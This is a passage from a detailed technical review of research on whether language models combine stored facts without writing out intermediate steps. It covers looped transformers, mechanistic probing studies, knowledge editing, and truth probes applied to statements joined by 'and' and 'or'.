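| practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| unpractised | practised | over 80% | 97% |
| practised | unpractised | near 0% | 97% |
| unpractised | unpractised | near 0% | 84% |

(The last column shows results for a repair described below.) The standard transformer could use a fact it had never combined with another as the first in a chain, but not as the last, even after 3.5 million training steps. It answered correctly when asked for that last fact on its own.

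This pattern may explain the puzzle that Balesni and colleagues left open. Nadia's favourite language is an unpractised first fact, but pretraining texts may often have used facts about Scala as a second step. This matches the second row of the table, where the network succeeds. In the held-out chains about couples and birthplaces, both facts are unpractised, as in the last row, where the network fails.

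If this is right, Llama should fail when the real fact comes first and the invented one second. For example, it might learn an invented favourite colour for Scala's creator and then be unable to give the favourite colour of the person who created Scala. The 17 data sets do not test this prediction, because the invented fact comes first in all of them.

### Why the network cannot reach an unpractised second fact

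Zhang and colleagues first used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate states into words as if they were its final output. The bridge entity became readable by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer began to rise in the layers after that. The network therefore seems to do the first lookup in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the network represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. To use a real-world example, the network might reach John Lennon from "the performer of Imagine" or from "the husband of Yoko Ono". They took a combined question and replaced the layer-5 state for the bridge entity with the state for the same entity from a different single fact. If the network still gave the right answer, the two states were interchangeable.

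Early in training, the states were mostly not interchangeable. States from practised facts became interchangeable around the time the network learned to answer new combinations of those facts. States from unpractised facts became so later, as the network learned to answer questions that began with an unpractised fact. When Zhang and colleagues inserted random noise instead, performance dropped, so the network's answer depended on this state. On this evidence, the network can use an unpractised first fact because it eventually leads to the same internal representation as a practised one.

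That leaves the second lookup. Zhang and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5. For single facts the prediction was almost perfect, which suggests that the answer was already present at that layer and the upper layers only converted it into an output. The formula did much worse for combined questions, so the upper layers must do something more complicated there.

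A further test supports this. Zhang and colleagues blocked the upper layers from using information at the entity's position in single-fact questions, and accuracy hardly changed. When they blocked the equivalent connection in combined questions, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

When a model learns a fact on its own, its lower layers learn to look the fact up and its upper layers learn to output the result. In a combined question, the bridge entity is available only at layer 5, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. They can do this only for facts the model has practised in combined questions. In effect, the network has to learn a fact a second time before it can use it as a second step. Writing out the bridge helps because the written name enters at the bottom of the network, where the lookup works.

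Balesni and colleagues deliberately taught the birthplaces to later layers, and their model still failed, which seems to conflict with this account. But they used questions that contained the name "Hay", so those layers learned to respond to the state that results from reading the name. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the upper layers on unpractised facts by feeding them the internal states that arise in the middle of combined questions. Their network became much better at using those facts as a second step, without training on any new combined questions. The form in which the upper layers receive the entity seems to matter, as well as which layers store the fact.

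### Looped layers

Zhang and colleagues prefer a looped transformer, whose upper four layers use the same parameters as the lower four. Whatever the network learns about a fact in the first pass is then available in the second. The last column of the table above shows the result.

The loop also forces the network to represent a bridge entity in the same form as a name it reads. The researchers compared the state of the bridge entity at the start of the second pass with the state produced by reading its name. On a scale where 1 means the two states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about 0 in the standard one.

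Training the upper layers separately did not work as well. When Zhang and colleagues trained them further on all the facts, in the form the lower layers receive, accuracy rose to nearly 100% for a practised fact followed by an unpractised one. In the reverse order, it fell from over 80% to about 6%, a trade-off that shared layers avoid.

The size of the improvement is less certain when both facts are unpractised. The main results give 84%, but an appendix gives about 60% for the looped network. Depth may explain some of the difference, because looped networks with more layers did better. On natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, two looped networks scored 62% and 66% when both facts were unpractised. Zhang and colleagues built these questions around 100 heavily connected people to get enough combined questions per fact. The data are therefore still much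 denser than most collections of real facts.

Other groups have found similar benefits. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped networks can combine facts they never combined in training, and that extra passes let them follow longer chains than they trained on, although too many passes make the answers worse. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes existing looped networks as slow to train and imperfect on facts that never appear in a combined training question. It proposes passing both word-like representations and ordinary hidden states from one loop to the next, and reports near-perfect accuracy with this method.

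But looping does not always help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used questions whose bridge entity appeared in no combined training question. A standard transformer, a looped transformer and DiscoLoop answered almost none of them. This test is harder than the one in the table, for which Zhang and colleagues held back 5% of the facts at random, so a typical bridge entity still had about 19 other facts that the network could train on. The held-out couples of Balesni and colleagues resemble the harder test, because each spouse belongs to only one chain.

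Zhang and Chen then built looped networks, called Baton, that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an input word. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer. When Zhang and Chen instead trained Baton to predict every token of a text, as real language models do, its accuracy rose and then fell. The second lookup got worse while the network could still recall both facts, so the compositionality gap grew during training.

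The press has reported that GPT-6 Astra has looped layers. Given these findings, looping could plausibly improve latent reasoning, but a loop alone does not guarantee an improvement under the usual training objective.

### Training a model to take hidden steps

Another repair keeps the ordinary layers and trains the model to produce intermediate steps that do not appear in its answer. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, added two small modules to a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. While the model reads a question, one module generates short notes from a late layer. The other compresses each note and adds it, at an early layer, to the tokens that follow. The bridge entity can thus return to the early layers before the model has finished reading the question.

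The researchers tested the method on two-hop questions about real facts. In one version, the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts. In the other, they chose questions to match facts the model had already learned.

| Method | Facts supplied in fine-tuning | Facts the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Written chain of thought | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |
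| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| iCoT | 28.8% | 36.3% |

Thinking States, the new method, matched the written chain of thought and was about 20% faster. Coconut, which replaces written steps with numerical states, did barely better than answering immediately. iCoT, which gradually removes the written steps during training, helped in one version and hurt in the other.

The comparison suggests that the content of the hidden steps matters as well as the extra computation. To train Thinking States, Amos and colleagues needed an example of each intermediate step and had to mark the point in the question where the model could first infer it. The steps are ordinary words that a person can inspect, so the method lies between latent reasoning and a written chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues cite a simpler result of the same kind for the small networks trained from scratch. Training such a network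 to write out the bridge entity raised its accuracy to nearly 100%, even when both facts were unpractised.

### A two-hop question with the facts in the prompt

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that putting the facts in the prompt does not remove the difficulty for models fresh from pretraining, which suggests that storing facts in the wrong layers is not the only cause. The study compares transformers with other kinds of network and tests the effect of Canon layers, which are small added connections between neighbouring tokens. It covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens.

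The two-hop test has seven sentences. Three give the birth years of three people. Three more each link another person to one of the first three who was born in the same year. The model must complete the last sentence with the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three stated years gives 33.3% accuracy.

Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text. Every other model stayed within 5 points of guessing. Changing the wording, or asking about cities or colleges instead of birth years, did not help. But when the prompt stated five people's birth years, including that of the person being asked about, all the models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly.

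If a model follows the link in a share p of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy on this test is p + (1 − p)/3, which equals 50% when p is 25%. The best models, which scored 50%, may therefore have followed the link only a quarter of the time.

Balesni and colleagues reported success with a model of about the same size, even though their prompts contained 22 facts instead of six. Several differences in the set-up could explain this. Their Llama 3 8B had been instruction-tuned, while Allen-Zhu's models had not. It had probably also seen far more text, since Allen-Zhu reports that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. Balesni and colleagues also gave 20 worked examples and allowed only valid answers, while Allen-Zhu gave no worked examples.

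The two studies also set different standards, so their results are compatible. Balesni and colleagues asked whether the model could combine facts at all, and emphasised that its accuracy was above zero. Allen-Zhu asked whether models could do so reliably, and treated 50% as a fragile partial success.

Neither result shows a permanent limit. In earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow links in a prompt when their training included examples of the task. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly from tables in the prompt. Ordinary web text seems to teach this skill slowly. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a network needs to practice combining facts as well as learn them.

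### From invented facts to ordinary ones

A success with invented facts is easier to interpret than a failure. Llama's answers about Nadia and Scala show that it can combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps. Its 20% score does not measure how often it does so with ordinary facts, because the experiment's 63 question types were not sampled from the many ways people ask about real entities.

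The failures with fully invented chains prove that a model can know both facts, and use them in writing, without being able to combine them immediately. They do not show that models treat ordinary facts the same way. The best reason for caution is that, in the same experiments, the same model went from chance to 20% when a real fact replaced one of the invented ones.

Balesni and colleagues partly defend the comparison with pretraining by pointing out that fine-tuning shares at least one of its limitations. Models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A", whether they learned the fact in pretraining or in fine-tuning. But the invented facts still differ from most real ones in how many texts mention them and in how many other facts involve the same entities.

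If large pretrained models work like the small network of Zhang and colleagues, the gap on a question depends mainly on how often the training texts used its final fact as a second step. This would fit the contrast between countries and years in SOCRATES, although nobody has counted the relevant texts for the models in that test. The average gap over many real questions would then depend heavily on how many of them end in a fact that the training texts often used this way.

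The models in these experiments are also small or old by current standards. GPT-4o is from 2024, and the network that Zhang and colleagues analyzed has only eight layers. Greenblatt and Subramani found that recent models do much better on unusual combinations of real facts, but the second fact in those tests is often well known, such as which element has a given atomic number. The tests therefore don't show whether a recent model could learn a new fact from a few documents and immediately use it as a second step.

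News that a model learns through a small amount of additional training is more like the invented facts than like a well-known fact such as the capital of France. A model used to check claims may therefore report the news correctly when asked about it directly but still misjudge a claim that depends on it.

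## What happens inside the model, and what follows from editing a fact

A wrong answer to a combined question does not show which step failed. A model that gives the wrong birthplace for Russ's spouse may not have identified Hay as the spouse, or it may have identified Hay but failed to retrieve Hay's birthplace. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by reading the network's intermediate results and then changing them.

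### How researchers read and change an internal state

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in a text, called the token's internal state, and each layer updates it. The logit lens, which Zhang and colleagues used on their small network, reads the states of earlier layers as if they were the final output. If the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" makes "Stevie" probable halfway through the layers, the network has probably identified Stevie Wonder by then. The method can miss information in early layers, which may hold it in a form that does not convert directly into words.

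Patchscopes uses the model itself to turn its internal states into text. Researchers copy a state from the model as it processes the question and substitute it for the placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung). The model then continues the text, and if the state represents John Lennon, it tends to write his name and describe him.

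Both methods show what someone can extract from a state, which may differ from what the network does with it. To test whether the network uses a state, researchers replace it and check whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues used this method, called patching.

### The first hop and the second hop

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for evidence of each hop separately. They used 45,595 questions of 52 types and three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

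The test of the first hop compared a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" with one about the mother of the singer of "Thriller". If the network identifies the singer, the logit lens should give "Stevie" a higher probability in the "Superstition" prompt than in the "Thriller" prompt. At the best layer, it did so in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

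For the second hop, they calculated whether a small nudge to the internal state, in the direction that most increases the readout for "Stevie", would bring the model's answer closer to its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It would in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest, so increasing model size improved only the first hop.

The smallest model showed both signs together in at most 46% of cases, against 25% by chance. If the two signs were unrelated, they would occur together in about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of cases, though the comparison is rough because the peaks come from slightly different layers. The model was therefore hardly more likely to be able to use the singer on questions where it had clearly found the singer.

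Some question types did much better than average. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed both signs in more than 64% of questions. The abstract gives this figure as more than 80%, but 80% is the threshold for a single hop, and the threshold for both hops is its square, 64%. One type that passed in all three models asks for the national anthem of the country led by a named president. Its bridge entity is a country, which is also the kind of bridge entity that models handled best in SOCRATES.

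These percentages measure how often a nudge helps at all, so its effect on the final answer could be tiny. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues wanted to find out whether a two-step route exists, even where another route mainly determines the answer.

### Finding the bridge too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where in the network each step of a two-hop question happens. They wrote 82,020 such questions and removed any that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", for instance, they checked that the model did not answer "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of Imagine. This filter is weaker than the document search behind SOCRATES, because a model may still have memorised a link between the whole phrase and the answer.

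They then compared questions that each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering both components correctly. These failures make up the compositionality gap. Using Patchscopes, they usually found the bridge entity in the early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the question. Information had to pass from the first position to the second, and blocking that transfer in the middle layers often changed the model's output.

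| Model | Bridge readable when the answer is right / wrong | Average layer where it first appears, right / wrong | Failures that back-patching can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 56% |
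| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 62% |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the network sometimes identifies John Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his spouse. The timing supports this conclusion only modestly. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in failures than in successes, but the delay was large relative to the network's depth only in Llama 3 8B. In the other two models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures.

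Their better evidence comes from back-patching, shown in the last column of the table. They recorded a state from a late layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at an earlier layer, so that it passed through some layers a second time. This corrected many failures, even though they didn't supply the bridge entity or add any text. The table gives results for the last token of the question. Across both positions they tested, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of failures.

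In the back-patching experiments, a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs, so the figures show what back-patching could achieve with a perfect choice of layers, which someone who did not know the answer could not make. Some repairs may also be luck, since trying so many pairs gives the model many chances to produce the right name. Back-patching kept every previously correct answer correct, but this is weak evidence that the method is safe, because it required only one harmless pair per question.

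Even so, the repairs suggest that many failing networks contained all the information needed for the answer but had no second chance to retrieve it. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues later found in a small network trained from scratch, and with the improvement from looping layers.

Patchscopes also recovered the correct final answer from the last token in 33% to 65% of the failures. However, it does this by feeding the copied state back into the model, whose layers process it further and may perform the lookup that the original attempt missed. The model may therefore not have had the correct answer before the readout. Decomposition raises the same doubt, since asking about the parts of a question may help the model produce an answer it didn't already have.

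### A two-step route beside a shortcut

These studies used open models from 2024 or earlier. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers first built a more readable substitute for the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that often matches a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the idea of naming a capital. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. One path led from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Another led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

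Because the substitute only approximates the model, the researchers tested the two-step path in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

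The swap is direct evidence that the model can use the bridge entity. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and no memorised link leads from Dallas to Sacramento, so the later part of the network must have looked up the capital of the state it was given. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, mainly when the replacement was not a US state.

This is a single example, and the model answers the question correctly. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. They offer the example as proof that the mechanism exists and don't estimate how common it is. SOCRATES would almost certainly exclude a question about Dallas and Austin, because the two cities must appear together in many documents.

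Anthropic has since reported that a model can use one internal representation to look up many facts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word that the model is ready to output. According to Anthropic's summary, once the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude could still recall simple facts but lost what the summary calls "higher-order cognitive functions". If that loss extends to two-hop questions, it would help explain how a model can state each fact but fail to combine them.

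An outside test, the LessWrong post *small models have a global workspace*, offers limited support. It repeats the readout and swap experiments with two-hop questions, but each sample contains only 7 to 37 correct answers, and there was no question that all five models got right.

### When the network skips the bridge

In the Dallas example, both routes were active at once. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the balance between them depends heavily on the task. They applied the logit lens to the three-billion-parameter Llama 3, using only cases where the model got both the components and the combination right.

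When the model turned a word into its antonym and then into Spanish, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word did. When it went from a film to the director's birth year, no sign of the director appeared. Whether the intermediate answer appeared could differ even between two tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 to a number and then doubling it, or adding 100 and then doubling.

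In most cases, the intermediate answer either clearly appeared inside the model or clearly did not. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each case by the answer's rank among all possible words at the layer where it ranked highest. In 82% of cases, it either ranked first or second or never reached the top ten.

The researchers traced the difference to how the model represents words. A language model assigns a point in a many-dimensional space to every word it can read and every word it can write. For some tasks, the same shift leads from each input to roughly the right output, as if every film were the same distance and direction from its director's birth year. The researchers estimated the best shift for each task from 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The trace of the intermediate answer was fainter in tasks where the shift worked better.

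The relationship had an r-squared of 0.65, meaning one measure accounts for 65% of the variation in the other. The average across all the models tested was 0.66. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) had already reported that a simple linear transformation between two categories of words can model how a network answers such questions.

Whether the intermediate answer was visible correlated only weakly with how often the model was right (r-squared of 0.22). Six of the 18 tasks had too few correct answers to include, so each correlation uses only 12 points. With so few points, chance alone could easily produce an r-squared of 0.22, though not 0.65. Either way, a correct answer is poor evidence that the network reached it through the bridge entity.

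Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts may have made the direct route more common than it is in ordinary use. They did not state the task, because naming the steps might have led the model to take them. The 2024 studies named both steps in every question, as people usually do.

The direct route matters for what a model believes because, if a network goes straight from a film to a year, its answer does not depend on which director it associates with the film. It could give the right director and the right year, but if either answer changed, nothing inside the network would keep the two consistent.

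### Longer chains and the order of the steps

If a network works through a chain one hop at a time, each bridge entity should become readable before whatever depends on it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and Llama 3 8B. They used chains of up to four hops from MQuAKE, a set of questions designed to test knowledge editing.

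The gaps in this table are calculated from counts of right and wrong answers. The layers are averages over the questions that each model answered correctly. The first bridge is read at the last token of the chain's starting entity, and the final answer is read at the last token of the question.

| Model | Hops | Gap | First bridge readable from layer | Final answer readable from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
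| GPT-J | 2 | 56% | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 73% | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 81% | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 41% | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 59% | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 59% | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable well before the answer, as the earlier studies found. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer becomes readable before even the first bridge entity, a pattern Liu, Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. On average in GPT-J, the first bridge entity becomes readable before the answer however many hops the question has, although on three-hop questions the answer appears slightly before the second bridge entity.

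They propose that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once, with varying strength, and that attention in the later layers picks out the relevant ones. On this view, the step-by-step sequence seen in two-hop questions is only the most probable pattern. A wrong answer can arise because the early layers retrieved too little or the later layers selected badly, and the internal readings for wrong answers showed signs of both.

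An answer that appears this early could also be a guess. A question that asks for a continent has only seven possible answers, so the network could guess correctly without following any links. Liu, Liu and colleagues selected questions by whether the model answered them and their components correctly, and did not screen out guessable answers.

Their intervention fits this explanation in GPT-J, the weaker model. They ran each question normally but replaced selected states with damaged versions. In GPT-J, damaging early states at the last few tokens of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than damaging the starting entity did. In Llama 3, damaging the starting entity had the larger effect. GPT-J therefore seems to have relied more on cues at the end of the question, which the researchers compare to intuition. They acknowledge that this interpretation is still a hypothesis.

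The inversion is a reason not to extend the one-hop-at-a-time account to long chains, but it does not count against that account for two-hop questions, where the researchers found no inversion.

### What a readable bridge proves

A readable bridge entity proves that the state contains enough information to recover its name, but not that the network used that information. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge in 46% of the questions the model got right and 46% of those it got wrong, so knowing that the bridge was readable would not help predict whether the answer was correct.

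Failing to find an intermediate answer inside the model proves even less, because the logit lens tests for a single token, usually the start of a name, and a network could represent John Lennon in a form the test misses. Khandelwal and Pavlick also used a version of Patchscopes and found much the same pattern, so it is less likely that the logit lens missed something. Still, "direct" in their study means that two methods found no intermediate answer, and a third might find one.

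Changing the bridge entity gives stronger evidence that the network uses it than reading it does. When replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the network changes the answer to "Sacramento", the network has used the inserted entity. But the experiment does not show how much Texas contributed to the original answer, because the direct path from Dallas also favoured Austin. To measure that, you would have to remove the bridge entity without replacing it and check how often the model still answers correctly.

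A network might represent "Texas" only because the text is associated with it, so reading that name from the network's internal state doesn't show that it judges "Dallas is in Texas" to be true. Truth probes look for a separate signal of whether the network treats a claim as true.

### Editing a component fact

Swapping Texas for California affects the answer to one question but doesn't change the model itself. Knowledge editing changes the network's parameters, so the new answer persists. It therefore directly tests whether the model uses one stored belief to answer both the separate and the combined question. If it does, an edit that changes the model's answer about who Stevie Wonder's mother is should also change its answer about the mother of the singer of "Superstition".

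Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE in 2023 to test edited models with multi-hop questions, and Cohen and colleagues studied the wider "ripple effects" of an edit in a paper that first appeared the same year. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues summarise this research as showing that the editing methods of the time mostly targeted single facts, and that the changes failed to spread to facts that depended on the edited one.

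The direct route would produce this failure. If the network has memorised a direct link from "Superstition" to Lula, a new fact about Stevie Wonder's mother cannot affect the answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues conclude that if a model recalls combined facts instead of inferring them, editing the component facts will never be enough.

The failure could also occur in a network that does go through the bridge. Zhang and colleagues' small network had to learn a fact a second time before it could use that fact as the second step of a chain. If large models work the same way, an edit may change the copy used to answer the separate question and miss the copy used in the chain.

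If this explanation is right, an edit should spread more easily when it changes who sang "Superstition" than when it changes who the singer's mother is, because the small network could usually use an unpractised fact as the first step but not as the last. If the model relied on memorised links instead, we would expect no such difference, since neither edit would change the link.

In a 2024 study by Yao and colleagues, cited by Liu, Liu and colleagues, models could still answer some multi-hop questions after the researchers had removed the first fact in the chain. The models may have reached the answer by a direct route that skips that fact. Or the removal may have been incomplete, so that the models could no longer state the fact but kept enough of it to continue the chain.

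### Whether the belief or the edit is at fault

The same doubt applies to every failed edit. Someone drilled to answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France does not come to believe it, and would still take a train to Paris to visit the French parliament. Similarly, an editing method may change a model's answers to a few phrasings of a question but leave the underlying information alone. The combined answer would then stay the same because the belief never changed, and the failure would not show whether the model has one belief or several.

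Liu, Liu and colleagues give two reasons to suspect the editing methods. Existing methods mainly alter the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, although the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, may also store knowledge. The methods also take their target from text centred on the subject of the fact, such as Stevie Wonder. His name never appears in a two-hop question, so the network has to retrieve the fact in different circumstances. Their measurements suggest that models retrieve a fact less well as part of a chain than when asked about it separately. Biran and colleagues add that editing can disrupt a model in other ways, so some wrong answers may come from general damage.

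Later editing research has tried to use what is known about the model's internal steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe two papers from 2025 that used the logit lens and patching and found that the bridge entity appears before the answer. One is *CaKE: Circuit-aware Editing Enables Generalizable Knowledge Learners*, by Yao and colleagues. If edits that take account of the internal steps do spread better, as its title implies, at least part of the earlier failure came from the editing methods.

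The ordinary compositionality gap also limits what any edit could achieve. In the counts from *Layer-Order Inversion*, Llama 3 8B answered 59% of two-hop questions correctly when it knew both parts, and 41% of four-hop questions when it knew all the parts. Even if an edit replaced a fact perfectly throughout the model, you could not expect the new combined answer more often than that. A fair test would use only questions the model answered correctly before the edit.

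In such a test, asking the model each combined question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with written steps, could also help distinguish the explanations. If the written steps use the old fact, the edit changed too little. If they use the new fact and reach the new answer, but the immediate answer is still the old one, the edit worked and the immediate answer comes from somewhere else in the network. An immediate answer that is neither the old nor the new one would suggest that the edit damaged the model or that the model failed to combine the facts.

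Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids the problems of editing, but it tests only whether a model can combine what it has just read. The dispute is about what the model has stored.

A successful edit would be more informative than a failed one. Suppose an editor changes only the answer to a separate question, and the immediate answers to many combined questions then change to match. That would be hard to explain without a stored fact that both kinds of question share. The test is valid only if the editor doesn't train the model on combined questions, because that training could create the connection the test is meant to detect.

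## Truth probes on statements joined by "and" and "or"

To use a truth probe, researchers don't need an answer from the model. It only has to read the statement.

### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers feed the model statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", one at a time and record its internal state at one layer, usually at the final token. In Llama 3 8B, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They then fit a linear probe to find the truth direction, along which true statements lie further out than false ones. A new statement's position along this direction is its score, and the statement is classified as true if the score is above a cut-off.

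In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found the direction simply by subtracting the average state for false statements, μ⁻, from the average state for true ones, μ⁺, so θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The score of a state x is θ·x. Logistic regression, the more common method, instead adjusts the direction to fit the labels as well as possible.

They used patching to choose where to read the model's internal state. They gave Llama 2 13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its internal states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Some of the replacements that pushed the model towards "TRUE" were at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop. The model therefore seems to store a summary of the whole statement there.

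Moving these states along the truth direction also changed the model's verdicts on Spanish translations. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones), the best direction for Llama 2 13B scored 0.85. But a direction trained on likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, scored 0.70, so a direction can affect verdicts without being a good measure of truth.

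Probes can also fail on negated statements. A probe trained only on statements without "not" may learn that Paris and France go together, and so judge "Paris is not in France" to be true. *Truth is Universal* traces the failure to two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". Training on statements with and without "not" separates the two directions. The paper's probe, trained this way, correctly judged 93.9% of single statements on new topics.

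### What a joined claim adds to the test

"Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Poland" joins a true statement to a false one. The model's internal state at the final full stop could represent the truth of the whole sentence, the truth of the last part, or a blend of the two. A probe's score is a verdict on the whole sentence only if the state represents the truth of the whole sentence.

Marks and Tegmark built the first datasets for this test, with 1,500 "and" statements and 1,500 "or" statements about cities. *Truth is Universal* extends them to six topics, with 500 statements of each form per topic.

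The two parts are independent in all the "and" sets, but in only one of the six "or" sets, the one about general scientific facts. In the other five, both parts are about the same thing. For example, one statement is that the Spanish word *carne* means "meat" or "seven". At most one part can be true, so these sets contain no "or" statements with two true parts.

Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

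A probe that perfectly classified the first part of each statement and ignored the second would still score 0.79 on the "and" sets and on the "or" set with independent parts, and 0.75 on the other five "or" sets. (These figures come from a calculation, not from the studies.) A score below about 0.8 is therefore not evidence that a probe combines the two parts.

### Transfer from single statements

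*Truth is Universal* reports that its probe, trained only on single statements, beat logistic regression and an unsupervised method on both "and" and "or" statements. The researchers also found that joined statements added no major new direction to the two they had already identified, though some structure remained outside those two. After they removed both directions from the training data, a probe trained on single statements about cities failed on other topics. When they added "and" statements to the training data, it could again judge joined statements on those topics.

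*Probing the Geometry of Truth* describes a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on all the single statements and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". On every topic, all four ranked true statements above false ones better than chance for both "and" and "or". They did notably worse on "or" than on "and" for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish words.

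The researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which a probe that reads only one part would easily achieve. The training statements covered all the facts in the test, so the probes may have relied partly on what they had learned about particular facts. The probes are less likely to have succeeded by random guessing, because the same kinds of probe scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on single statements about animals when the researchers gave the model random parameters, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

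The researchers suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret, but the test sets differ in more than the connective. In those three topics, every "or" statement contains at least one false part, even when the whole is true. A probe that reacted to any false part would rank the "and" statements perfectly and the "or" statements no better than chance.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on single statements to predict the model's own answer of "True" or "False". In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for probing was 14 on single statements and 16 on a mixture of joined and more varied claims. The researchers suggest that the model needs the extra layers to process "and" and "or", although the varied claims could also explain the shift. These probes predict the model's answer rather than whether the statement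 is true, so if the model misjudges an "or" statement, a probe that correctly predicts its answer gives the wrong truth value.

### A tally that looks like truth

Even a perfect AUROC on both forms would not show that the model represents the truth of the whole sentence. Suppose its state at the full stop records only how many parts are true (0, 1 or 2). The shares in this table are for sets in which the parts are independent and half of the statements are true.

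| True parts | Share of "and" statements | Correct verdict on "and" | Share of "or" statements | Correct verdict on "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | false | 50% | false |
| 1 | 41% | false | 41% | true |
| 2 | 50% | true | 9% | true |

The tally ranks every true statement above every false one in both sets, so its AUROC is 1.0 in each. A true "and" statement has a tally of 2 and a false one has less, while a true "or" statement has a tally of at least 1 and a false one has 0.

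No single cut-off works for both, however. When exactly one part is true, the "or" statement is true and the "and" statement is false, but their tallies are the same. A cut-off between 1 and 2 classifies all the "and" statements correctly but only 59% of the "or" statements. A cut-off between 0 and 1 does the reverse. Either way, accuracy on an equal mixture of the two forms is 79%.

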